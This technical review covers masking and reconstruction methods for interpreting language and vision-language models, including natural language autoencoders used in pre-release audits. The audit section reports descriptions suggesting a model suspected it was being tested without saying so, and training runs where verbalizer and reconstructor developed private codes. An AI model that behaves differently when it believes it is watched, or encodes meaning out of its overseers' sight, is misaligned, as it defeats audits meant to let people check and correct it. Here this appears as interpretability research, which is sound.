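Hiding words in pairs is not always enough. If three words carry the same information, only hiding all three has an effect. With one target and 20 other words, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million possible sets. Measuring all the pairs takes 211 runs of the model, including the runs with one word or none hidden. Computing exact Shapley values requires a run for every set, so methods such as SHAP estimate them from a sample. A researcher who already suspects a particular group,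 such as all the words that mark the plural, can hide it in one extra run. That shows whether the group matters but not which of its members the model uses.

Hiding larger groups also makes the input less natural. Shapley values give equal weight to every number of visible inputs, so about half of the comparisons use inputs with more than half of the content missing. This again favours masked diffusion language models over BERT, because every number of hidden tokens is equally common in their training if the masking rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

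Random masks seldom expose relationships that involve many tokens, however. Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a longer version of XOR, in which one bit depends on $k$ others scattered through a string. The visible bits determine a hidden member of this group only if the other $k$ members are all visible. When each bit is hidden with probability $t$, the chance that exactly one of the $k+1$ bits is missing is

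$$P_S = (k+1)\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[t(1-t)^k\big]$$

If $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this equals $1/(k+2)$. A quarter of random masks reveal the relationship for XOR, where $k = 2$, but only one in 12 do when $k = 10$. A small transformer trained with such masks still learned the rule quickly. Under the other masks, even a model that knows the rule can only guess any hidden member of the group, so a probe that averages over random masks will underestimate how much the model has learned.

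## Reconstruction tests on a model's internal activations

Reconstruction tests can also use a model's activations instead of its input. One version tests how much of a sentence a model can restore from the activation of a single word. Others start from something easier to interpret, such as a list of grammatical features or a written description, and test how well it predicts the activation.

### Restoring a sentence from one word

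Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Probing*, measured how much a word's activation reveals about the rest of the sentence. For "Buddy chased the cat", with "Buddy" as the source word, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the full sentence and store the activation of "Buddy" at every layer.
2. Run the model again on "Buddy" followed by three mask tokens.
3. At each layer of this second run, replace the activation of "Buddy" with the stored one.
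4. Record the probability of the original word at each masked position.

Since "cat" is no longer in the input, any information about it has to come from the stored activations.

The baseline is an input made up entirely of mask tokens, without the position embeddings that normally tell the model where each token stands. Kim and colleagues call the resulting probabilities the lexical prior, and expect them to reflect general facts such as how common each word is. If $q$ is the baseline probability of a word and $p$ its probability given the stored activations, the gain is the log odds ratio

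$$\text{LOR}(p,q) = \ln\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

For example, if the probability of "chased" rose from 0.001 to 0.01, its odds would be about ten times as high and the log odds ratio would be about 2.3.

On 10,000 sentences, the true word was among the model's top ten predictions 22.1% of the time for BERT, 7.9% for RoBERTa and 8.2% for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Kim and colleagues conclude that an activation contains information more abstract than the identities of the surrounding words. The low rates may also reflect the difficulty of restoring a sentence from one word, since these models trained with most of the text visible.

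The gain was larger for words close to the source word and fell most sharply between one and two positions away. It was also larger for words with a direct grammatical link than for unrelated words. More distant links in the parse tree helped only in BERT. Linked words usually stand close together, so the effects of grammar and distance overlap.

Kim and colleagues then tested which part of the activation was responsible. Before the first layer, a token's vector combines a static embedding, which is the same for that word in every sentence, with a position embedding. Giving the model only this input vector for the source word worked about as well as inserting the stored activations. The stored activations helped BERT slightly for some kinds of word pairs, but made little difference or worsened the results in RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The results worsened most for common phrases such as "United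 States", where the source word alone predicts its neighbour.

Most of BERT's gain seems to come from position embeddings. Log odds ratios sum when components are added one after another. BERT's total gain averaged roughly 7 or more at every distance between words. With position embeddings already in place, revealing the source word added at most about 2.5 for any type of grammatical relation, and the stored activations added about 0.1. The rest must come from restoring the position embeddings that the baseline lacked, and that part of the gain does not measure anything about the source word.

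Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that the later layers contribute nothing. The mismatch between a stored activation that reflects a full sentence and its masked neighbours may add noise. They suggest masking only the word to be restored, which would be closer to how the models were trained.

### Predicting activations from known features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of a trained probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activation from several groups of features. They then remove one group, fit the regression again and measure how much worse it predicts. Their error measure is the unexplained variance,

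$$\text{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared prediction errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the same sum for a prediction that always gives the average activation. Suppose UV is 0.40 with all features, 0.43 without the grammatical ones and 0.55 without the ones that identify words. Grammar then contributes 0.03 beyond the other features, and word identity contributes 0.15.

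The encoding probe corrects a weakness of trained probes, whose scores for different properties are not comparable because some properties are easier to predict than others. It measures the contribution of each property on the same scale. In wav2vec2, a speech model, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity on that scale. The accuracy of trained probes might suggest the opposite, since they identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%.

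Correlated properties are the other problem. Many words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category, so a trained probe can predict the category just by identifying the word. An encoding probe includes both properties and tests whether adding the category to the word improves the reconstruction.

Reconstruction tests and trained probes can give very different results, because a property can be decodable even if it accounts for very little of the activation. In the last four layers of a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers, removing speaker identity raised the unexplained variance to nearly 1, while removing speech sounds barely changed it. Trained probes could still identify speech sounds from those layers at better than baseline accuracy.

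In BERT, removing word features increased the error most, but removing syntactic features also increased it. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT encodes syntax beyond what word identity explains. However, their syntactic features include word position and sentence length. BERT receives position directly as input, so some of the effect of removing these features may have nothing to do with grammar.

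Duplicated evidence can also mislead an encoding probe, so Shen and colleagues remove feature groups both separately and together. They caution that a group with more or richer features can appear more important, and that the method shows statistical association rather than what the model uses.

### Rebuilding an activation from a written description

An encoding probe can only detect features that the researcher chose to include. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use free text instead of a fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. They train two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the activation verbalizer (AV), receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$.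 The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), reads the description and estimates the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The reported result is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the unexplained fraction. It is 0 for a method that always predicts the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

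An NLA uses a text description as its bottleneck instead of a mask. The reconstructor has to recover the whole activation from that description, without access to any part of the original. The score therefore measures whether the description is sufficient to recover the activation, whereas a masking test measures whether one part of the activation predicts another.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and the scores reach 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's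 output close to the language it learned from the summaries.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. The researchers rewrote every reference to the rabbit rhyme in the description to fit a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, a technique known as steering. Steering succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

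### Use in audits

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for problems in its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began responding in that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

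NLAs have also produced descriptions in which a model appears to suspect that it is being tested, although it never says so. These descriptions were more common for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less common when the prompts were more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. The comparison shows that something in the model differs between the two situations, but not that the difference is a belief about being tested.

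Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence that a verbalizer does more than guess at the text around an activation. They fine-tuned copies of four models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, and applied verbalizers trained only on the original models. They compared copies of the same model at positions where the text was identical and contained none of the secret words. The descriptions included the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text cannot account for this difference, so it must come from the activations.

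Describing every token takes a lot of compute, because each description is about 130 tokens long. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out where auditors should look. The best guide was usually the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. On three of their four datasets, reading 5% of positions retained 95.8% of the success rate from reading them all.

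In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs reveal information that a model has but cannot report. Mossing also worked on the original method. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to infer a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This advantage may shrink in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the same facts much more accurately from the text alone.

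### Whether good reconstruction makes a description true

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. In the more cautious research paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. They look for themes that recur across descriptions and check their findings with other methods.

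Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to identify the activation from the reference to "sorry" alone, so the claim about the model's purpose could be missing or false without much effect on the score.

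Claims about purpose do affect reconstruction, as in the rabbit experiment. Šekrst and Geld accept this objection, but reply that the score depends on where the words move the estimated activation, and that false words could move it to the same place. They also cite a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but the trend was noisy, and false claims did not become rarer during training. The test did not cover claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

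Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. The method changes one claim $c$ in a description $z$ to a false alternative, runs the reconstructor again and calculates

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the changed description and $\tilde{r}$ is a similarity score, equal to 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The logic is the same as in measuring the effect of masking a word, except that the change is to the description.

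For a publicly released NLA built on Qwen-2.5-7B, the average reconstruction score was 0.84. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on reconstruction, while masking their content words made it collapse. Dingeto concludes that reconstruction depends on the general meaning of a description and depends little on its specific facts.

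A claim among the other 98% may still be true but unnecessary for reconstruction. The 2.1% is also a lower bound, since in a control test the method detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Repetition may hide some effects as well. If a description mentions a rabbit five times, changing one mention may make little difference, so an edit like the one in the couplet experiment has to change every mention.

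Dingeto also found a more serious failure in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "lamp" whenever the story contained a mirror, and the reconstructor could learn to read "lamp" as "mirror", so the false description would still be useful for reconstruction.

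A separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes. For the parts of the descriptions that contained them, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims still affected it. It is unclear how common such codes are in large models. According to Šekrst and Geld, the team that developed NLAs looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and found little evidence of them.

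A higher reconstruction score does not always make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All the scores improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method a model used to solve a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction may displace details useful to an auditor.

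### Proposed remedies

Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. In the last 50 training steps, they also used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. These changes made the verbalizer's claims about the input text substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The changes did not help the verbalizer show whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, which cannot be determined from the input text.

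Dingeto found that changing only the verbalizer was not enough. Rewarding it for claims that affected reconstruction raised its training score but did not improve the results of a separate audit. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, changes the training of the model under study. Small linear classifiers predict chosen content $y$ from the activation $h$, and their loss becomes part of the model's own training objective:

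$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the model and the classifiers, and $w$ is the weight of the added term. The added term trains the model to keep the chosen content easy to read from its activations.

In the artificial setting, new verbalizers then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Its verbalizer's claims that a word had appeared in the text were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. The activation contained the content, but the verbalizer expressed only part of it.

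Dingeto therefore recommends checking descriptions with a separately trained probe. In Pythia-160M, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without it. Dingeto then edited the descriptions to include false words that lowered the reconstruction score least. The probe still scored true claims higher 95.2% of the time with RECAP, but only 50.8% without it, which is about chance.

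RECAP has to be part of the model's training and protects only the content chosen in advance. It also doesn't show that the model uses this content, since changing the activations barely affected the model's behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from single training runs on small models.

Šekrst and Geld propose testing the claims against the model's behaviour. An auditor would edit a claim about what an activation does and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions were the same, the claim would remain unverified. If they differed, the auditor would steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want reports to separate claims that identify an activation from claims about its purpose, and to include the known rate of false claims.

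This test could refute a claim despite a good reconstruction score, but its results can be ambiguous. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded" changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld note that the edit may have acted like a new instruction rather than altering an existing belief. Steering can also fail for reasons other than the claim being false, as it did about half the time in the rabbit experiment, so a single failure is weak evidence against a claim.

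### Removing noise from activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a model on activations directly, without text or labelled features. Their model learns to remove noise. For an activation $z_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$, the input is

$$z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$$

where $t$ ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The model learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, which allows it to remove the noise in small steps. This differs from masking because noise affects every number in the activation but, unless $t$ is 1, leaves some information about each. A mask would remove some numbers completely and leave the rest intact.

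Luo and colleagues trained these models on one billion activations from a middle layer of Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then mixed activations from the larger Llama with noise in equal parts, restored them and inserted them back into Llama. Llama's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned directions. The two methods discard different information before reconstruction, so this comparison doesn't show which models the activations better.

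They also tested how well a single unit could distinguish the two answers in 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text concerns a baseball player. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the unit | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Llama's own neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Denoising model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The denoising model can also reduce the damage from interventions. Strong steering may produce an activation unlike any the language model normally computes, which makes the output repetitive or incoherent. Adding noise to the steered activation and then removing it with the denoising model made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising loss might also identify unusual activations.

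The main limitation for probing is that the model treats each token's activation separately. It cannot use the activation of "Buddy" to restore that of "cat", so it cannot measure how the two depend on each other. It would also fail to detect the mismatch in reconstruction probing, where the stored activation is normal by itself and unusual only beside its masked neighbours. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together in future work.

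## Hiding words and image regions in vision-language models

A picture and its caption describe the same scene, so a model that combines them should predict a hidden caption word better when it has the picture. Researchers test this by hiding a word and running the model with the whole image, with only the object the word names removed from the image, and with no image. The difference in performance between the whole image and no image measures how much the picture helps. Removing only the object's region shows how much of that help depends on the object itself rather than its surroundings.

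Most of the early tests used models from 2019 and 2020, such as LXMERT, ViLBERT and UNITER, which extend BERT to images. A separate network, called an object detector, draws boxes around likely objects and turns each box into one vector. The model then processes these vectors along with the caption tokens. A researcher can remove an object by replacing its vector with an uninformative one.

### The image-loss difference

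Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language*, subtract the model's loss on a hidden word with the image from its loss without the image. If $w$ is the word, $c$ the rest of the caption and $v$ the image, the difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{image}}(w) = -\log p(w \mid c) + \log p(w \mid c, v) = \log\frac{p(w \mid c, v)}{p(w \mid c)}$$

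This is CPMI with an image in place of the second word. In one of their examples, the caption is "A person performs a stunt jump on a motorcycle". LXMERT's loss on "motorcycle" was 0.25 with the photograph and 3.96 without it, a difference of 3.71. Without the photograph, the model's top guesses were "building", "wall", "beach", "field" and "street".

Another of their captions can show all three conditions. The probabilities here are invented.

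| Hidden word in "A tiger is eating the carrot" | Whole image | Tiger's region removed | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

For "tiger", the image-loss difference is $\ln(0.60/0.01) \approx 4.09$. Removing the tiger's region alone raises the loss by $\ln(0.60/0.12) \approx 1.61$, and removing the rest of the picture as well raises it by another 2.48. The 2.48 includes any information found in both the tiger's region and its surroundings. For "is", the image-loss difference is only 0.03.

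### Which words need the picture

LXMERT's original training program masked 15% of caption tokens at random. Captions have only about 20 tokens, so it masked nothing in 36% of sentences. Between 45% and 50% of the masked tokens were punctuation or stop-words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Bitton and colleagues tested the trained model on about 214,000 sentences and counted how often the correct token was among its top five predictions.

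| Hidden tokens | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89% | 78% |
| Stop-words and punctuation | 98% | 96% |
| Content words | 76% | 56% |

Masking tokens at random understates how much the model uses vision. Removing the image lowers the score by 20 points when the masked tokens are content words, but only about half as much when they are chosen at random, because the text alone determines so many of the randomly chosen tokens.

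The top-five score also misses part of the effect. Bitton and colleagues report exponentiated losses. On the ordinary log scale, removing the image raised the loss by about 1.4 for content words and 0.7 for stop-words and punctuation, so the typical probability of even a stop-word or punctuation mark roughly halved. Some of this effect may be missingness bias, since they removed the image by switching off the layers that bring visual information into the text.

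Words for objects had the largest image-loss differences. The difference was smaller when the object was not in the picture, as in "Is there a tiger in the image?" asked about a picture with no tiger. The picture does not show which absent animal the question names, so a small difference here does not mean that the model ignores the image.

Bitton and colleagues also trained a version of LXMERT to predict only object words. It restored 4% of stop-words and punctuation, compared with 98% for a model trained with random masks, and 22% of attributes such as colours, compared with 70%. Yet it answered questions about attributes slightly more accurately (64.0% against 63.2%). A model's failure to restore a class of words may therefore show only that it was not trained to restore them.

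### Vision for language, and language for vision

A model may use the picture to predict words without using the words to predict the picture. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (*Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, 2021) tested both directions with a method they call cross-modal input ablation. They compared LXMERT, ViLBERT, UNITER, VisualBERT and VL-BERT, all trained on the same captioned images with the same objectives. The test set had 1,000 photographs with five captions each, and human annotators had linked phrases in the captions to boxes in the photographs.

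To test whether the model uses vision to predict language, they hid a phrase such as "girl" and removed either the matching image region or the whole image, replacing the removed vectors with the dataset's average vector. To test whether it uses language to predict vision, they hid a region and removed either the matching phrase or the whole caption. The model then had to predict which of 1,601 object classes the region contained, and they scored it by the divergence between its probabilities and the object detector's.

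The models used images to predict words much more than they used captions to predict image regions. Removing the whole image worsened word prediction by up to 25%, while removing the whole caption worsened region prediction by only 1% to 10%. Removing just the matching phrase worsened region prediction by 0.5% to 3%. Word and region prediction use different losses, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but all five designs showed a similar imbalance.

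Frank and colleagues looked for the cause by retraining some of the models. Changing the loss for the visual task, starting from random weights instead of BERT's, and training on images before captions each made little difference. They then checked the visual targets on 10,159 examples where the noun in the caption was one of the detector's classes. The detector's top prediction matched the noun only 38% of the time, although the right class was among its top ten predictions 75% of the time.

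Frank and colleagues suspect that training on these labels taught the models to ignore the text, because a caption is little help in predicting a label that often contradicts it. Scoring the models against the human labels did not change the result, so noisy scoring cannot be the whole explanation. Frank and colleagues did not train a model on clean labels, so their hypothesis remains untested.

The surroundings complicate the other direction. Removing only the named object had a small effect on word prediction compared with removing the whole image. One reason is that the detector's boxes overlap, so a box around a tennis player's whole body still shows much of her after the researcher removes a tighter box. Frank and colleagues therefore removed every box $b_j$ that covered enough of the target $b_i$, using the measure

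$$\text{IoT}(b_i, b_j) = \frac{|b_i \cap b_j|}{|b_i|}$$

with a threshold of 0.5. The more common measure divides by the combined area of the two boxes. It would give only 0.1 to a box that contains the whole object but is ten times as large, and the box would stay in the input. When Frank and colleagues lowered the threshold and removed more boxes, the measured effect of the object grew. The result for a single object therefore depends on how much of its surroundings the researcher removes with it.

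### Guided masking of verbs

Verbs are a harder test than nouns because an action may not be visible within a single box. Earlier work tested verbs through image-text matching, in which a model judges whether a caption fits a picture. In 2021, Hendricks and Nematzadeh built a dataset for this called SVO-Probes, which pairs a caption such as "A girl sitting on grass" with one picture that fits and one that differs in the subject, verb or object. On the verb pairs, their model accepted 93.8% of the matching pictures but rejected only 27.8% of the mismatched ones, and they concluded that such models understand verbs poorly.

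Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, hid the verb instead and reached a more favourable conclusion. In their method, guided masking, the researcher chooses which word to hide based on the ability being tested. They used only pictures that matched the sentence and counted a success if the verb was among the model's top five predictions, ignoring differences of form such as "sits" and "sitting". They tested four models on 11,571 pairs from SVO-Probes and 10,345 from V-COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday actions that already had human-written captions.

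| Verb in top five | SVO-Probes | V-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 73.9–74.6% | 80.2–81.3% |
| Subject's region removed | 71.5–72.2% | 78.5–79.8% |
| Whole image removed | 59.6–62.9% | 72.5–76.3% |
| BERT, text only | 36.1% | 58.5% |

Beňová and colleagues say that visual input improves verb prediction by "only 11% or 15%". This figure matches the gap between each model's scores with and without the image, although they discuss it alongside BERT. The models' lead over BERT on SVO-Probes is about 38 points. On V-COCO, removing the image lowered scores by only 5 to 9 points, so most of the correct verbs were predictable from the captions.

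The two kinds of test give different results partly because they have different criteria for success. Suppose a model is given a photograph of someone walking and assigns "walking" a probability of 0.40 and "running" 0.35. Guided masking counts this as a success, although a model with such close probabilities might well accept either caption in a matching test. In a 2025 version of the paper, Beňová and colleagues call guided masking "complementary" to matching, which fits the evidence better than treating it as a refutation. A stricter test would compare the probabilities of the right verb and a particular wrong one, with and without the image.

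Image-text matching has its own problems. Beňová and colleagues found that ViLBERT's accuracy on SVO-Probes rose from 46.3% to 65.2% when they masked the whole image. This happened because the model rejected nearly every caption without visual input, and about two-thirds of the pairs were mismatched. The models had also trained on randomly chosen wrong captions, which they could usually reject easily without attending to the verb.

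Guided masking can also undercount correct answers. An answer counts as correct if the caption's verb is among the model's top five predictions, so the model can rank "running" above "jogging" and still be marked correct. But if the caption says "laying" and the predictions include "resting" but not "laying", the answer is marked wrong even though "resting" describes the picture. Accepting more predictions would fix some of these errors but would also let in more low-probability verbs. The fifth prediction already has an average probability of only 3%.

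Removing the subject's region lowered accuracy by just 1 to 3 points across the two datasets. The surroundings may still show the action, as a wave does in a picture of surfing. The procedure may also have removed the wrong region, because it relied on the detector's labels to find the subject.

### Choosing a text-only baseline

The language prior is strong in captioning because captions follow familiar patterns. Measuring how much the image adds therefore requires a good estimate of what text alone can predict, but both obvious baselines are flawed. Ordinary BERT was not trained on the captions, so its low score on SVO-Probes partly reflects an unfamiliar style of text. A vision-language model with the image removed retains what it learned from captions, but it receives an unnatural input.

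Frank and colleagues avoided both problems by training BERT further on the same captions, without the images. Its loss on the hidden phrases fell from 7.44 to 5.39 bits. The vision-language models' loss was lower than 5.39 with the image and higher without it. The images therefore helped, but by less than the models' drop in performance without them suggests. Similarly, *World-to-Words* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on captions to estimate the best performance possible without images.

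*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) uses an even more closely matched pair of models, which Haley and colleagues introduced in 2025. They compared PaliGemma, a vision-language model fine-tuned to write captions, with its own language component fine-tuned on the same captions without the images. The resulting dataset gives the surprisal of each word (its negative log probability) in 213,677 captions in 30 languages. Seeing the image made surprisal more even within captions, as one would expect if the image helped most with words that are hard to guess from the text.

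### Filling blanks with generative models

PaliGemma belongs to the generative type that has largely replaced the BERT-like models. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, and a language model then produces text from left to right. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the language prior of such a model as the probability of an output $y$ given only the text prompt $x$, and measures the contribution of an image $v$ as

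$$\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term is the image-loss difference for one token, but a left-to-right model has only the text before that token. When it predicts "tiger" in "A tiger is eating the carrot", its only text context is "A". The score therefore attributes to the image information that a masked model would get from "eating the carrot", so scores from the two types of model cannot be compared on the same scale.

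Researchers use these differences to find the words that depend on the picture. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) replaces the picture with an uninformative image instead of removing it, then selects the tokens with the largest differences. *ScaleCap* (2025) treats a small difference as a sign that the model may have invented a detail. But a correct, predictable word such as "is" also has a small difference, so a small difference alone doesn't show that the model invented something.

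Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, put the full sentence in a prompt, with a blank for the model to fill. They tested five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families on 2,839 captions, and human reviewers accepted any completion that fitted both the caption and the picture. This avoids much of the problem of marking valid synonyms wrong, but it requires human labour.

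In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, and a model may answer "volleyball" because the text suggests it. Fang and colleagues measure the strength of such a prior by comparing the model's text-only guess $\hat{w}$ with the correct word $w^*$:

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid x)}{P(\hat{w} \mid x) + P(w^* \mid x)}$$

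If a model gave "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02, the score would be 0.97. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.002 would produce the same score, even though the model would not have given either word a high probability. A high score can therefore mean that the right word was improbable, not that the wrong one was probable. In all five models, wrong completions were more common when scores were higher.

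Fang and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about the pictures. In cases where Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-only guess after receiving the image, it correctly answered 92.9% of questions about whether the correct activity or object was present and 87.5% of questions about who was doing what, but only 16.1% of questions about false relationships, such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" They interpret this as a failure to exclude misleading cues. But the correct answer was "yes" to the first two kinds of question and "no" to the last, so a general tendency to say "yes" would produce much the same pattern. The BERT-like models had a similar tendency to accept wrong captions.

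Small changes in a caption's wording can change the model's completion. In one caption, Fang and colleagues replaced "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", which weakened the prior without changing the visual facts described. They selected their examples to show that the effect exists, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Measuring each model against its own prior

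Other tests use pictures that contradict expectations. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. Most of the models asked to report what he wrote gave the correct total, 114. Benchmarks of this kind usually assume that every model has the same expectations, but Ma and colleagues found that models agreed on less than 80% of their text-only answers. The models could also answer more than 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks correctly without an image.

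Their own benchmark has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about unusual but possible scenes. They first ask each model the questions without the pictures and discard those it answers correctly. They then add the pictures and count how often the model gives the same wrong answer. For models whose probabilities are available, they also calculate how much the picture raises the log odds of the correct answer. This measure, which they call visual information gain (VIG), is essentially the log odds ratio from reconstruction probing.

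| Model | Kept its text-only answer | Correct with picture | Average VIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | not available |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | not available |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% | 10.6 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5% | 42.9% | 4.4 |

The measures can rank models differently. Qwen3-VL-8B has a higher VIG than InternVL3.5-38B but keeps its wrong answer more often. VIG uses log odds, which give great weight to changes near certainty. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to the VIG, although the image-loss difference is only 0.01. A model that gives extreme probabilities can therefore get a high average VIG without answering more questions correctly.

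Judging by Ma and colleagues' overall figures, larger models rely less on the prior, though they still rely on it. The rate of keeping the text-only answer fell from 51.5% to 30.0% between the smallest and largest InternVL3.5 models, and from 63.2% to 37.0% in the Qwen2.5-VL family. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reliance on the prior does not improve with scale, citing categories in which larger models did no better. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its rate of keeping the text-only answer from 42.7% to 47.7%.

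### Removing regions from generative models

Researchers can remove an object from a generative model's input by replacing the object's visual tokens just before they enter the language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced them with an average token, started the model's answer with "It is a", and compared the next word with and without the replacement. Replacing an object's tokens caused more errors than replacing a similar number of random ones. According to the paper, a model can still name a removed object from its context, so a correct answer does not prove that the removal failed.

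*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the boundary problem by shrinking or expanding the removed area by one or two tokens. In three models, removing an object's tokens impaired both naming and locating it, with a larger effect on locating it. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applies the same kind of removal to questions about spatial relations, again with random tokens as a control.

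These interventions come after the image encoder has combined information from across the picture, so background tokens may already contain information about the object, and object tokens about the background. The tests locate information in the encoder's output, which is different from showing the model a picture without the object.

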